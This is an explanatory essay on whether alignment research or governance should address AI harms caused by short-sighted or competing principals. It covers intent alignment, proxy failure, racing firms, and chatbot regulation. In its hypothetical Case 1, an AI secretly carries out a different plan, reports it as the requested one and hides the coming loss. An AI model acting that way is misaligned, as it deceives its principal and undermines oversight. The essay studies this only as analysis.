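# Should alignment researchers or governance deal with AI failures caused by short-sighted principals?

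## How an obedient AI can still serve short-sighted goals

AI alignment is technical research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. AI governance covers the laws, company policies, standards and treaties under which people build and use AI. Alignment researchers mostly study failures that begin in the system itself, such as when it learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. Harm can also begin with the people who give the instructions. A company may tell an AI system to raise this quarter's profit, and the system may do so competently and without deceit, but in a way that harms the company's customers two years later. Whether alignment researchers or people in governance should deal with that kind of harm is disputed, and the answer affects what researchers study, what funders pay for and what would count as success.

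The *principal* is the person or organisation an AI system acts for, such as a user, a company or a government. The term comes from economics, where a principal, such as a shareholder, hires an agent, such as a manager, who may serve some other end. *Short-termism* means giving near-term results more weight than is justified by the long-term interests of the principal or the people affected. A firm with two months of cash left has good reason to care mostly about the next two months, so its impatience is not short-termism. A *principal-driven failure* is harm that follows from what the principal wanted, or was under pressure to want, rather than from the AI departing from those wishes.

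### What intent alignment covers

Most of the dispute depends on a definition from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property *intent alignment*, for instance in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The longer name is useful because other writers use "alignment" more broadly.

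Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or misjudge H's tastes, and still be aligned. If the assistant buys apples believing that H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to do what H wants. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what H prefers, weighing how much the decision matters against how annoying the question would be. Alignment in this sense is "a statement about the motives of the assistant, not about their knowledge or ability", so learning more would make the assistant better at the job without making them more aligned.

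Christiano's definition does not require H's wish to be wise. He deliberately excluded that question, partly because the problems outside the definition seemed less urgent, and he acknowledged that a broader definition would also be defensible.

Christiano pointed out that the definition's phrase "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying", and he considers working out what it means part of the alignment problem. A manager can want this year's bonus, want the firm to prosper and prefer not to think about the conflict between the two. An AI system that tries to do what this manager wants could reasonably act on either wish. So the distinction between a misaligned AI and a short-sighted principal is clear only when the principal's wishes are clear.

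### Christiano's story about measurable goals

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) gives several examples: clicks for what users like, students' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. Another of its examples is Google's use of the hours people spent watching YouTube as a proxy for how happy they were with the videos. A proxy can be informative for years and then fail once somebody tries hard to raise it, since there are usually ways to raise the number without advancing the goal.

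Christiano (2019) built a scenario of civilisation-wide failure on this gap in *What failure looks like*. When people discuss short-sighted goals, they bring up Part I of the two-part essay, "You get what you measure". Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

Christiano contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. Someone trying to persuade Bob can use trial and error, because the result is easy to observe and arrives soon. Someone trying to help him decide well has no such signal, so they need to understand why a given kind of help leads to a good decision. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing effective control over resources. In each pair, the measurable goal is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens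 the difference because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for those that improve a measured result.

People then use that power in the only way they can, by giving AI systems proxies for the things they care about. This works well for a while, but over time pursuing the proxies stops serving the goals. Companies, whose value is measured by profit, end up making that profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces raise the public's reported sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People notice some of this and patch the proxies, but the system grows too complex for unaided human reasoning, so the patches too have to be found by trial and error against some measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and a state that slows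 down falls behind economically and militarily. Human intentions about the future, which now mostly determine what happens, lose influence to the pursuit of whatever is easy to measure.

This scenario has no data behind it, and its readers have disagreed about what it describes. Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, discussed it in January 2021 as a story about competitive pressure, in which rivalry pushes companies and governments to adopt narrow AI tools that optimise simple metrics, and the accumulated harm becomes a catastrophe. Ngo doubted that the pressure would be strong enough to cause this. The largest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve and could afford to pass up some profit, and governments already regulated finance and health care heavily against much smaller dangers. Ngo also thought that growth came more from innovation, which is hard to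 measure, than from optimising metrics.

Christiano answered that the story made no claim about narrow tools and did not assume that competition increases. In the story, measurable goals become easier to pursue relative to other goals, so organisations that have them become more successful and control a growing share of resources, even if competition does not increase. Ngo then added a note to the essay saying that competitive pressure did not seem to be the intended interpretation, and no longer fully endorsed that part.

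Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about substance. Ngo argued that measurable goals win only where success depends on people who look at metrics, and that a company pursuing revenue growth for its own sake is more likely to go bankrupt than one pursuing sustainable growth. Christiano replied that money and long-run survival are also measurable. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned training. Developers train a system on short tasks and then use it on long ones, and it may carry over a habit of following instructions or of getting high ratings from whoever gave the instructions. Which habit carries over is a question about what the system is trying to do, so it belongs to intent alignment.

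Christiano's *What failure looks like* introduces both of its parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, restated the premise that developers have learned to build powerful systems that pursue easy-to-measure objectives, but not ones that pursue hard-to-measure objectives. Part I therefore describes AI that is not aligned, and does not prove that aligned AI would still wreck the future for the sake of quarterly profit.

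Competition matters at a later step, where it helps explain why people who can see the damage would not stop it. Clarke gives the example of a police chief who realises that a predictive algorithm is biased. Dropping the algorithm would probably raise the department's reported crime rate and hurt the chief's career, so the algorithm stays. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, questioned in a comment whether this was a case of short-sighted incentives, since a far-sighted chief might also prefer less crime at lower cost with some algorithmic bias to more crime at higher cost with human bias. Clarke agreed, and added that such a choice can entrench the algorithm or set a precedent for later ones. We therefore can't tell whether choosing the measurable goal was short-sighted without knowing the consequences of the alternative.

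Part I is therefore weaker evidence about failures caused by principals than its frequent use in this debate suggests, but it is still relevant. Christiano writes that machine learning will amplify institutions' existing habit of favouring easily measured goals. Companies, police forces and legislatures had this habit before AI, and better-motivated AI systems would not by themselves remove it.

### One firm and three ways to fail

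A small example separates the possibilities. A firm must choose between two plans. Plan S earns 10 this year and costs 30 later, a net loss of 20. Plan L earns 6 now and 6 later, a net gain of 12. (The unit could be millions of dollars.)

Suppose a decision-maker values one unit of later money at *w* units of money now. Then S is worth 10 − 30*w* and L is worth 6 + 6*w*, so S is worth more only if *w* is below 1/9. If "later" means next year, that is a discount rate of more than 800 per cent. Ordinary costs of capital are far lower, so preferring S is short-termism by any reasonable standard.

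**Case 1: the AI is misaligned.** The manager asks for L, but the AI carries out S, reports it as L and hides the coming cost. This could happen if developers had trained the system by rewarding it for the profit shown in the first year's figures, which would make it a small-scale version of Christiano's Part I. Perfect intent alignment would fix this, because a system trying to do what the manager wants would carry out L, leaving the firm better off by 32.

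The diagnosis depends on the concealment. If the AI had chosen S because it honestly failed to foresee the 30, it would be aligned but ill-informed by Christiano's definition, and the remedy would be better forecasting.

**In Case 2, the principal is short-sighted.** The firm pays its manager a bonus on this year's profit, and the manager expects to have left before the 30 falls due, so *w* is zero for this manager. The manager understands both plans, wants S and asks for it. A perfectly intent-aligned AI carries out S, and making it more faithful or more capable only makes S go more smoothly.

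The accounts show a profit of 10 and then a loss of 30 whether the AI was misaligned or the manager was short-sighted. To tell which, an outsider needs a record of what the manager asked for and what the AI disclosed.

The way to fix the manager's short-sightedness is to change the pay contract. If the bonus included later results at even one-eighth of their value, S would be worth 6.25 to the manager and L 6.75, so the manager would ask for L. The contract would have to still apply after the manager changed jobs, and somebody would have to trace the later loss to the earlier decision, which is often the hard part.

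An AI that obeys the manager could be called misaligned if the firm's owners are the true principal, because the definition takes H as given and does not settle who H is. But treating the owners as the principal leaves much of the problem unsolved, since somebody must decide that the AI should side with them against the person who gives it instructions every day. It also doesn't help if the owners themselves want a quick profit, or if the 30 falls on customers or the public and never appears in the firm's books.

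The short-sighted manager does not fit well into the usual categories of AI disaster. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes the three standard ones as misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it and its creators did not; and accident, where it came about through error. The manager does not want the loss of 30 but does not care about it, the AI has no aim of its own, and nobody has made a mistake. Grace considers something close to this a likely route to bad outcomes, in which AI gives a set of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not care about.

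**In Case 3, principals compete.** Two rival firms each decide whether to rush a product or hold back, perhaps by testing it for another six months. The payoffs below include all later costs, so neither firm's manager is short-sighted.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

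Each firm gets 6 if both hold back and 3 if both rush. But if only one rushes, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Each firm therefore does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 3 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An intent-aligned AI adviser at either firm will correctly recommend rushing if the firm cares only about its own payoff and cannot bind its rival.

Reforming only one firm does not help, because if A alone holds back, its payoff falls from 3 to 1 and B's rises to 10. Changing a single contract is enough to fix the manager's bad bonus, but here the payoffs have to change for both firms. A penalty of more than 4 for rushing makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, provided that somebody can detect rushing and collect the penalty.

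Repeated dealings can sometimes keep firms from rushing without a regulator. Suppose the firms face this choice every year with no known end, each can see what the other did, and each threatens to rush every year after the other first rushes. Each firm then does at least as well by holding back, provided it gives next year's payoff at least 4/7 of the weight of this year's. Below that threshold, the 10 it can get now outweighs the later years of 6 it would lose. Short-sighted principals therefore make competition between principals harder to escape. The two problems will often occur together in real industries, but they call for different remedies.

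Perfect intent alignment fixes Case 1 but not Cases 2 and 3, though it may make them less severe. An aligned system might warn the manager about the 30, or help two rivals draft an agreement and check that both keep it. But the manager can ignore the warning, and the rivals still need a reason to sign.

Responsibility for the manager's bonus and the rivals' race could be divided in three ways. Alignment researchers could keep to intent alignment and leave the wishes of principals to others. Governance could set rules for principals, while technical researchers supply the tools for measuring and checking compliance. Or alignment research could itself cover the incentives that shape what principals ask for.

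## The case for keeping alignment research to intent alignment

People who want to keep alignment research narrow accept that a short-sighted manager or two racing firms can do great harm. They argue that alignment researchers should leave those harms to others, because getting an AI system to try to do what its principal wants is a separate and more pressing problem.

### Christiano's two reasons

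In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano left other subproblems out of his definition because he thought they were "much less urgent" and would probably need "totally different techniques".

Correcting a misaligned AI requires people who understand machine learning. But for the firm choosing between Plan S and Plan L, knowing how neural networks learn is little help in rewriting the manager's pay contract, and lawyers and economists have worked on executive pay for decades. In the discussion beneath the essay, Christiano complained that a broad definition of alignment would include many problems that people would face even if no one built AI. He thought this was not so different from counting unsolved problems in physics as alignment.

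In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. He also expected AI to speed up everything else, so conflicts that might have taken centuries to arise would come within years. A nuclear war in that period would look like an AI disaster to an onlooker. Christiano compared this to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought it reasonable to count risks this way, but said that such risks were in some sense "not our risks to deal with". He thought they would fall to a later civilisation run largely by AI systems, and that it would get through them only if some of those systems were looking out for human interests.

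This suggests that a problem needs work now if it will do its damage before AI systems are competent enough to help with it. Intent alignment meets this condition, since nobody can safely hand the problem to systems whose motives are in doubt. Christiano did not say it was the only problem that does. Among the other early risks, the one that scared him most was that AI would change how people think about what they want and lead them to conclusions they would once have rejected, with nobody outside the process to notice.

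Some failures caused by short-sighted principals are also urgent, because a firm that rushes out a product next year will do so before any AI system can redesign its incentives. Urgency alone is therefore not a reason to exclude these failures from alignment research. A better argument is that they call for different skills.

### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah restated Christiano's idea in a comment on the essay. Researchers had often split the task into *definition*, specifying the behaviour people want, and then *optimisation*, building a system that produces it. Shah read Christiano as instead splitting it into *motivation*, building a system that is trying to do what people want, and *competence*, making the system good enough at it to succeed.

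Shah thought that treating intent alignment as its own subproblem isolated the urgent difficulty. A well-motivated system that lacks competence will make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause something like human extinction, although he and Christiano both allowed that it might accidentally build an unaligned successor. If a powerful system optimises for a written definition of what people want, even a slight error in the definition can lead to very bad results, much as clicks fail as a measure of satisfaction. Shah was optimistic that slight flaws in a system's motivation would do less harm. He also pointed out that people can already be motivated in the right way. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals.

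He listed drawbacks as well. The split is informal, and in 2018 researchers had done little work based on it.

Later in the discussion, Shah argued that if an operator would, on reflection, approve of an AI system stopping them from doing harm, then solving motivation should be enough, because a well-motivated system would do it anyway. If the operator would not approve, the designer needs another basis for deciding what the system should do, and has to explain why the operator would use such a system. The manager with the one-year bonus would buy a product that carries out Plan S without objecting. To prevent that, somebody would have to bind every seller or take the choice of software away from the manager, and neither is a machine learning problem.

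Two critics doubted that an AI's motivation can be cleanly separated from its competence. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, used the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the system's assumptions about how people behave are wrong, it may infer entirely wrong goals. Kosoy asked whether such a system is still trying to do what the person wants, and saw no clear line between being wrong about someone's wishes and pursuing something unrelated to those wishes. She concluded that intent alignment was too ill-defined and too weak a condition to cover the urgent core of the problem.

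Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, objected that researchers could not solve the two parts separately and then combine them. A perfect imitation of a well-meaning person would solve motivation, but it offers no obvious way to exceed that person's abilities. Shah accepted this drawback but still expected that solving motivation would remove most of the danger. But both objections are about how to describe what happens inside an AI system, so neither gives alignment researchers a reason to study managers' bonuses.

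### Whether aligned systems could arrange cooperation themselves

The race between two firms looks like a harder case for the narrow view, since improving one firm's AI adviser does not make it in that firm's interest to hold back. Kosoy argued in 2021 that aligning each system with its own principal might still be enough.

Kosoy was replying to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had described a future in which automated companies trade with each other faster and faster and eventually use up resources that people need to live. Her first reaction was that these AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not serve their owners. After Critch answered, she set out his argument as she understood it. Keeping a system aligned makes it somewhat less capable, so competition pushes companies to give up alignment, and those that refuse go out of business. Systems designed to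 cooperate could make deals that let all of them stay aligned. Companies would want such systems because cooperators do better, so research on cooperative AI could prevent the catastrophe.

Kosoy thought the argument had merit but also a weakness, because once people know how to align one system with one principal, they can ask that system to design the cooperative AI. Uncooperative systems would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if each saw even a small chance that the others would do the same.

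The payoffs for the two racing firms show why a small chance might be enough. Suppose firm A's adviser commits to holding back if it can confirm that B's adviser has made the same commitment, and to rushing otherwise. If B's adviser has made it, both firms hold back and A gets 6. Otherwise both rush and A gets 3, as it would have done anyway. If *p* is the probability that B's adviser has made the commitment, A's expected payoff is 3 + 3*p*, which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above zero.

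This assumes that the advisers never make mistakes about each other. Suppose instead that an adviser with no commitment can pass for a committed one a tenth of the time. A then averages 2.8 if only A commits, because B sometimes tricks it into holding back alone, and 3.7 if only B commits, because A sometimes tricks B. Committing is then the better choice only if *p* is above 8 per cent, or above 40 per cent if the deception works three times in ten. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems can verify one another's commitments, which is itself a technical question. Kosoy called the reduction of cooperation to alignment plausible and said the matter needed more research.

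Timing is another difficulty. Carl Shulman, who took part in the same discussion, agreed that capable aligned systems could do this technical work. But he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI, who would not yet have such systems to advise them. Another participant imagined well-intentioned military AI systems that are bad at bargaining and persuade their governments to adopt hair-trigger commitments, leading to a war that begins too quickly for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be given this authority should be able to forecast the danger. The other participant was less sure that leaders would wait until systems could do so. Leaders might see the systems do well in other fields, feel pressure from rivals and delegate too soon.

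Kosoy's argument also applies only to principals who would all gain from an agreement, like the two racing firms. The manager with the one-year bonus has nothing to gain by giving up Plan S, so an aligned adviser would have no deal to negotiate.

### How Google DeepMind drew the line

Google DeepMind made a similar division in a plan published in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), in particular systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It deals only with severe harms, meaning those large enough to significantly harm humanity, and groups the risks into four areas by the kind of remedy that might work.

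| Risk area | How the harm arises | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Main focus |
| **Misalignment** | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Main focus |
| **Mistakes** | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Out of scope, because standard safety engineering should make severe harm unlikely |
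| **Structural risks** | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Out of scope |

Shah and colleagues define *structural risks* as harms from interactions among people and AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. They add that the causes work slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. For example, AI systems could gradually take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity loses control, or people's values could become fixed because everyone consults the same AI assistant about moral decisions.

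Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks for two reasons. Each risk often needs its own approach, and AI developers are poorly placed to address these risks because the remedies often require new norms or institutions. The first reason resembles Christiano's point about techniques. However, Shah and colleagues describe governance as at least as important as the technical work, and they do not say that structural risks matter less. They also note that better alignment techniques would help with structural risks too.

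The difficulty of creating norms and institutions is a reason for a company to hold back, but a weaker one for an alignment researcher at a university or government institute. A company in a race also has a conflict of interest if it writes the rules for the race. DeepMind's division of labour therefore does not settle what the whole field should study.

The two racing firms fit the definition of a structural risk exactly, because reforming either one alone would not help. The case of the manager with the one-year bonus fits DeepMind's first three areas no better than it fits the usual categories of misuse, misalignment and accident. It is not a structural risk either, since changing this one manager's behaviour would have prevented the loss. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas do not cover everything, and one firm's loss is far too small for their plan anyway. If thousands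 of managers made the same choice, the total harm might be severe, but changing any one manager's behaviour would not prevent it, so the problem would be structural and still out of scope.

The plan also weakens Shah's earlier argument that operators would not use a system that works against their wishes. It defines both misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent, and it proposes training models to refuse harmful requests. So a developer can impose some limits that a user would not choose. However, the developer would lose more customers by refusing to help with profitable but short-sighted plans than by refusing to help with cyberattacks, and a competitor could offer a product that refuses less.

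Shah and colleagues compare their approach with earlier plans from two other laboratories. They put more weight on robust training, monitoring and security than Anthropic did in 2023. OpenAI's 2022 plan centred on automating alignment research, whereas Shah and colleagues see automation as a way to speed up the work rather than as its main aim. These differences concern technical method, not whether a laboratory should take on structural risks.

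*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even perfect alignment to a fixed target, at one level of organisation, may leave severe risks to society. It concludes that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them. Someone who favours a narrow scope for alignment research can agree with this. Christiano never claimed that intent alignment would be sufficient, and Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture. Anyone arguing that alignment researchers should widen their work would also have to show that these researchers are the right people to design the political and institutional measures.

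### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai found Shah's split useful but objected that it moved some problems Dai considered crucial and urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which implied that they were less important. These problems included helping people better understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems.

Dai thought that even well-motivated systems could unintentionally corrupt people's values. They might give people power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or invent entertainments far more addictive than today's video games and social media. They might also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments while trying to help. Alignment would also not protect people from each other. If Alice stands to gain by manipulating Bob, an AI aligned with her will not stop her from using it to do so. Alice, the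 principal, would cause that failure, though she need not be short-sighted.

Christiano conceded part of the point. He said that it was bad to use a definition to imply that some research deserved more or less priority, and that he should not have written the sentence giving his two reasons. Later in the discussion he partly took this back. He now thought the sentence did express what he meant, because a term for one high-priority problem is more useful than a term that covers both important and less important ones. He still wanted people to compare the problems openly, and said he would be happy to fund work on Dai's.

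Christiano put the chance of AI becoming solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" (roughly, time measured by how much happens) at more than one in three. He thought misalignment would then destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value, which makes the expected loss about 0.3 per cent for each of the 20 years. He thought work on how society's values change was maybe ten times less cost-effective than alignment work. Dai considered the two dangers comparable and put each above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived in that time.

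Dai also argued that the field was neglecting the corruption of values even by Christiano's estimate of the danger. In 2018 Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mostly on motivation and knew of none working on the corruption of values. Christiano agreed that the ratio should be about ten to one, which would have meant two people working on the corruption of values. These numbers were rough personal guesses, but their agreement on staffing did not depend on whose estimate of the danger was correct.

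Shah instead answered that he had been thinking only of technical problems when he called motivation the urgent part, and that he classed Dai's problems as strategy. He expected their solutions to come mostly from changing what people do, and he was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate. Dai asked why the same optimism did not apply to motivation. If people can coordinate that well, they can delay AI until researchers have solved alignment, and then alignment is not urgent either.

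Shah replied that halting AI development would interfere with something already under way, while people could still set norms for uses of AI that did not yet exist. He thought people accept rules more easily when the rules bind only their future selves. Dai pointed out that AI development had once been in the future too, and asked whether people should have expected to coordinate against it then. Shah had already said he was looking for reasons behind an intuition and would not be surprised if those reasons were wrong. His argument for leaving Dai's problems to others therefore depends on a forecast about human coordination that he was not very confident in.

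Dai and Christiano nearly agreed on terms. Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad field and "AI alignment" for the narrow problem, and Dai thought this the best choice on its merits if everyone would adopt it. But usage did not settle that way. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) discusses three concepts of alignment in the machine learning literature and argues that a realistic measure can promote one while working against another. It advises researchers not to confuse policy distinctions with distinctions of scientific scope. Christiano's two reasons combined them, since whether a problem needs different techniques is a question of scientific scope, while its urgency is a policy matter that can change from year to year.

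Dai also wanted to limit what alignment includes. In Dai's view, the broad field should cover problems that AI makes much worse, and problems that AI did not cause but that the design of AI systems might best solve. Alice's manipulation of Bob easily qualifies, because AI could make manipulation far more effective. The manager's bonus is a weaker candidate, since the usual remedy is a better contract. It would qualify if AI made plans like S much easier to find and carry out, as Christiano's own story about measurable goals suggests it would.

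## The case for governance setting the rules and technical researchers supplying the tools

The manager's bonus and the race between two firms are both problems of incentives, which economists, lawyers and legislators have worked on for far longer than AI researchers have. One answer is therefore to leave the rules to governance. Technical researchers would still have plenty to do, because lawmakers cannot enforce a rule about AI systems if nobody knows how to check whether a company has followed it.

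### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of alignment that other writers often conflate. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effect on anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. By "operator" Korinek and Balwit mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so the operator is a principal. They read Christiano's definition of intent alignment as largely about direct alignment, since an operator may want something that greatly harms others.

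In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. The example has two versions, which differ only in Mark's reaction. In the first, he is dismayed, because he set too narrow a goal and did not foresee the side effect. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, he learns about the polarisation and changes nothing. The model has done what he wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment.

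Direct alignment requires an operator to work out a goal and convey it to the system, and the system to turn it into the right actions. Better engineering helps with each of these steps, but it would not help with the Mark who changes nothing, because he gains from the time people spend on the network while other people are harmed. Economists call this harm an *externality*, an effect on people who did not agree to it and receive no compensation. Individual and group goals conflict wherever there are large externalities, and Korinek and Balwit conclude that somebody has to govern the conflict. They do not want to eliminate every externality. A system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having, provided that somebody has taken the lost jobs into account.

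Somebody also has to decide what society wants. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method can combine people's rankings of options into a complete and rational ranking for society, unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect the rankings on which nearly everyone agrees. If people agree that A is better than B and C but disagree about which of B and C is better, a system that prefers B to A is socially misaligned. They leave the choice between B and C to politics or to the operator.

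An AI system that wins customers from a rival imposes a large cost on that rival, but Korinek and Balwit still count the system as socially aligned if the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. The two firms' race to release a product is therefore a social failure only if people broadly agree that the rushed products are bad for them. Their framework also covers the case of the manager's bonus, because it applies social alignment to groups as small as a single company. An AI that helps the manager at the owners' expense is misaligned at the level of the firm. A sole owner who ruins the business through impatience but harms nobody else imposes no externality, so that kind of short-termism falls outside their framework, and few people would want a government to police it.

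### Four ways to change what a company wants

Korinek and Balwit name four instruments for achieving social alignment: social norms, laws, markets and architecture. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig used the same list in the 1990s to explain what constrains people's behaviour. Korinek and Balwit discuss norms and laws in most detail. They class taxes as laws, although taxes work by changing prices. Their proposal to impose norms directly on AI systems is closest to architecture.

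Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, which people talk to for friendship or comfort. The company can tune the chatbot to maximise the time people spend on it or offer a more restrained version. Users enjoy both versions equally. The figures below are invented and are in dollars per user per month.

| | Tuned for time spent | Restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Company's profit** | 10 | 7 |
| **Harm to users and their families** | 6 | 1 |
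| **Profit minus harm** | 4 | 6 |

Without intervention, the company tunes for time because that earns it 3 dollars more. A policy instrument has to more than offset those 3 dollars to change the company's choice.

*Social norms* could do so if enough parents cancelled subscriptions and enough engineers refused to work on the product. Korinek and Balwit point out that norms among developers already influence which systems companies build. Norms can also change what people want, whereas a fine only makes it more expensive to act on. An engineer who is ashamed of keeping lonely teenagers up at night doesn't need a penalty. But a corporation can't feel shame, so norms affect it only through the people who work for it, buy from it or own it.

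Laws can ban a product, set minimum standards or give injured people the right to sue. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans twelve features in companion chatbots when they talk to users under 18, including flattery and outputs that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the text has no rule for counting violations. If every affected child counted as one, the company in the example would lose money once the state collected the full penalty for more than about one child in 8,300 each month. If a court counted the whole product as one violation, a company with a million young users would gain $3 million a month and pay at most $25,000. The attorney general can also seek damages and the profits from a violation.

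*Markets* change the company's choice through prices. A tax equal to the harm would leave the company with 4 from the version tuned for time and 6 from the restrained one, so it would choose the restrained one. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans where an activity is useful in moderation, and note that the revenue can go to the people harmed. But it is hard to find out that the harm is 6 and not 2. A tax on hours of use would be easy to apply, but it would also fall on hours that do people good.

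*Architecture* means what the product makes possible. A developer could train the underlying model not to plead with users to stay, so that companies building on it could not easily offer the more addictive version. Korinek and Balwit argue that society should increasingly impose norms on AI systems directly, as well as on operators. This limits what an unethical operator can do and helps a well-meaning but inexperienced one avoid mistakes. It can also make bad conduct easier to find. They note that bias is easier to establish in an algorithm than it was in loan officers who each made individual decisions.

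The timing of a penalty matters a great deal for a short-sighted company. Suppose the company will have to compensate everyone it harms, but only after several years in court. Tuning for time then earns it an extra 3 now but costs it an extra 5 later. The later cost deters the company only if it values later money at more than 60 per cent of present money, and it would not deter the manager with the one-year bonus at all. A tax due this month would deter that manager, and so would a safety audit that the company has to pass before launch. Rules for short-sighted principals therefore work best when they bring the cost forward. Deferred bonuses, one existing remedy for corporate short-termism, instead push the reward back.

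### What economists and lawmakers can do that alignment researchers cannot

Korinek and Balwit contrast economists, who usually take the goals of a worker or manager as given and design a contract around them, with alignment researchers, who try to give an AI system the right goals in the first place. Nobody can train the right goals into a company, just as nobody can with a worker, so the older economic theory of incentives applies to companies.

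Policymakers also have working precedents to follow. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI, based on the environmental assessments that US agencies routinely carry out before they approve a highway or an oil pipeline. Compulsory assessments would make operators look for harm their systems cause, which they sometimes do not know about and otherwise have little reason to investigate.

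A government can also bind every competitor at once. If one company makes its chatbot less addictive, users may move to a rival. New York's law applies to any companion chatbot used in the state, wherever the company is based, so no company gains an advantage there by refusing to comply. The two racing firms needed this kind of penalty for rushing, and neither could have imposed it on the other.

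Such laws still have limited reach. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI, that President Trump has warned states not to, and that governors admit the federal government could do much more than they can. Countries that race each other have no higher authority to govern them. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups generally agree on less. Global rules would therefore have to rest on the few points nearly everyone accepts, such as avoiding human extinction.

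Governments also have the authority to overrule a principal. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfectly altruistic operator who runs an AI system according to society's preferences. If those preferences change, or the operator misreads them, the operator becomes a dictator. The same would be true of an alignment researcher who trained models to override customers for the customers' own good. Voters can remove a legislator who makes that mistake, but not a researcher. Authority is a better reason than expertise to leave the rules to governance, because researchers could learn economics but would still lack a mandate.

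### Showing that a demand can be met

Lawmakers who have this authority can still ask for things that nobody knows how to build. In 2020, the researcher Andrew Critch argued that present-day technical work could help most by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society, such as the demand that AI be fair.

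Under this approach, researchers try to foresee what people will demand over the next 10 to 30 years, then work on methods for meeting those demands and publish their findings. Legislators and professional bodies usually pass a standard only if it looks technically achievable, so published methods make it easier to pass. Large companies can claim that a demand is impossible to meet when the methods are ten years away, but that claim is harder to maintain once the methods exist, and harder still once one company uses them. Critch warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because people would then stop trusting such claims.

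Critch cited machine learning fairness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of research that meets existing demands. He thought computational social choice, the study of ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision, would meet a future demand.

The ban on flattery in New York's law is a useful test of this idea. A company might object that nobody can distinguish flattery from encouragement. But Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model commented on an argument that the user said they liked or disliked, and its evaluation agreed with the user's view 80 per cent of the time. The experiment covers only one form of flattery, but a regulator could run a similar test on every chatbot on the market.

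Shah and colleagues also explain how alignment research could help regulators write better rules. If developers can train a model towards any target they choose, governments can regulate with what the researchers call "fuzzy specifications", instead of being limited to simple requirements that software can meet reliably, such as displaying a warning after a fixed time. For example, a regulator could require that a chatbot never encourage a child to keep secrets from adults who could help, and leave the developer to train for that in all the ways it might come up.

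Work on intent alignment would then help governments as well as companies. The same techniques would let a company train its chatbot more precisely to keep people talking, so somebody still has to decide what the chatbot should be trained to do. Shah and colleagues list social companions that distract people from real relationships among the structural risks outside their plan, and say that deciding what counts as a solution to such problems may need a broader political discussion.

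### Technical AI governance

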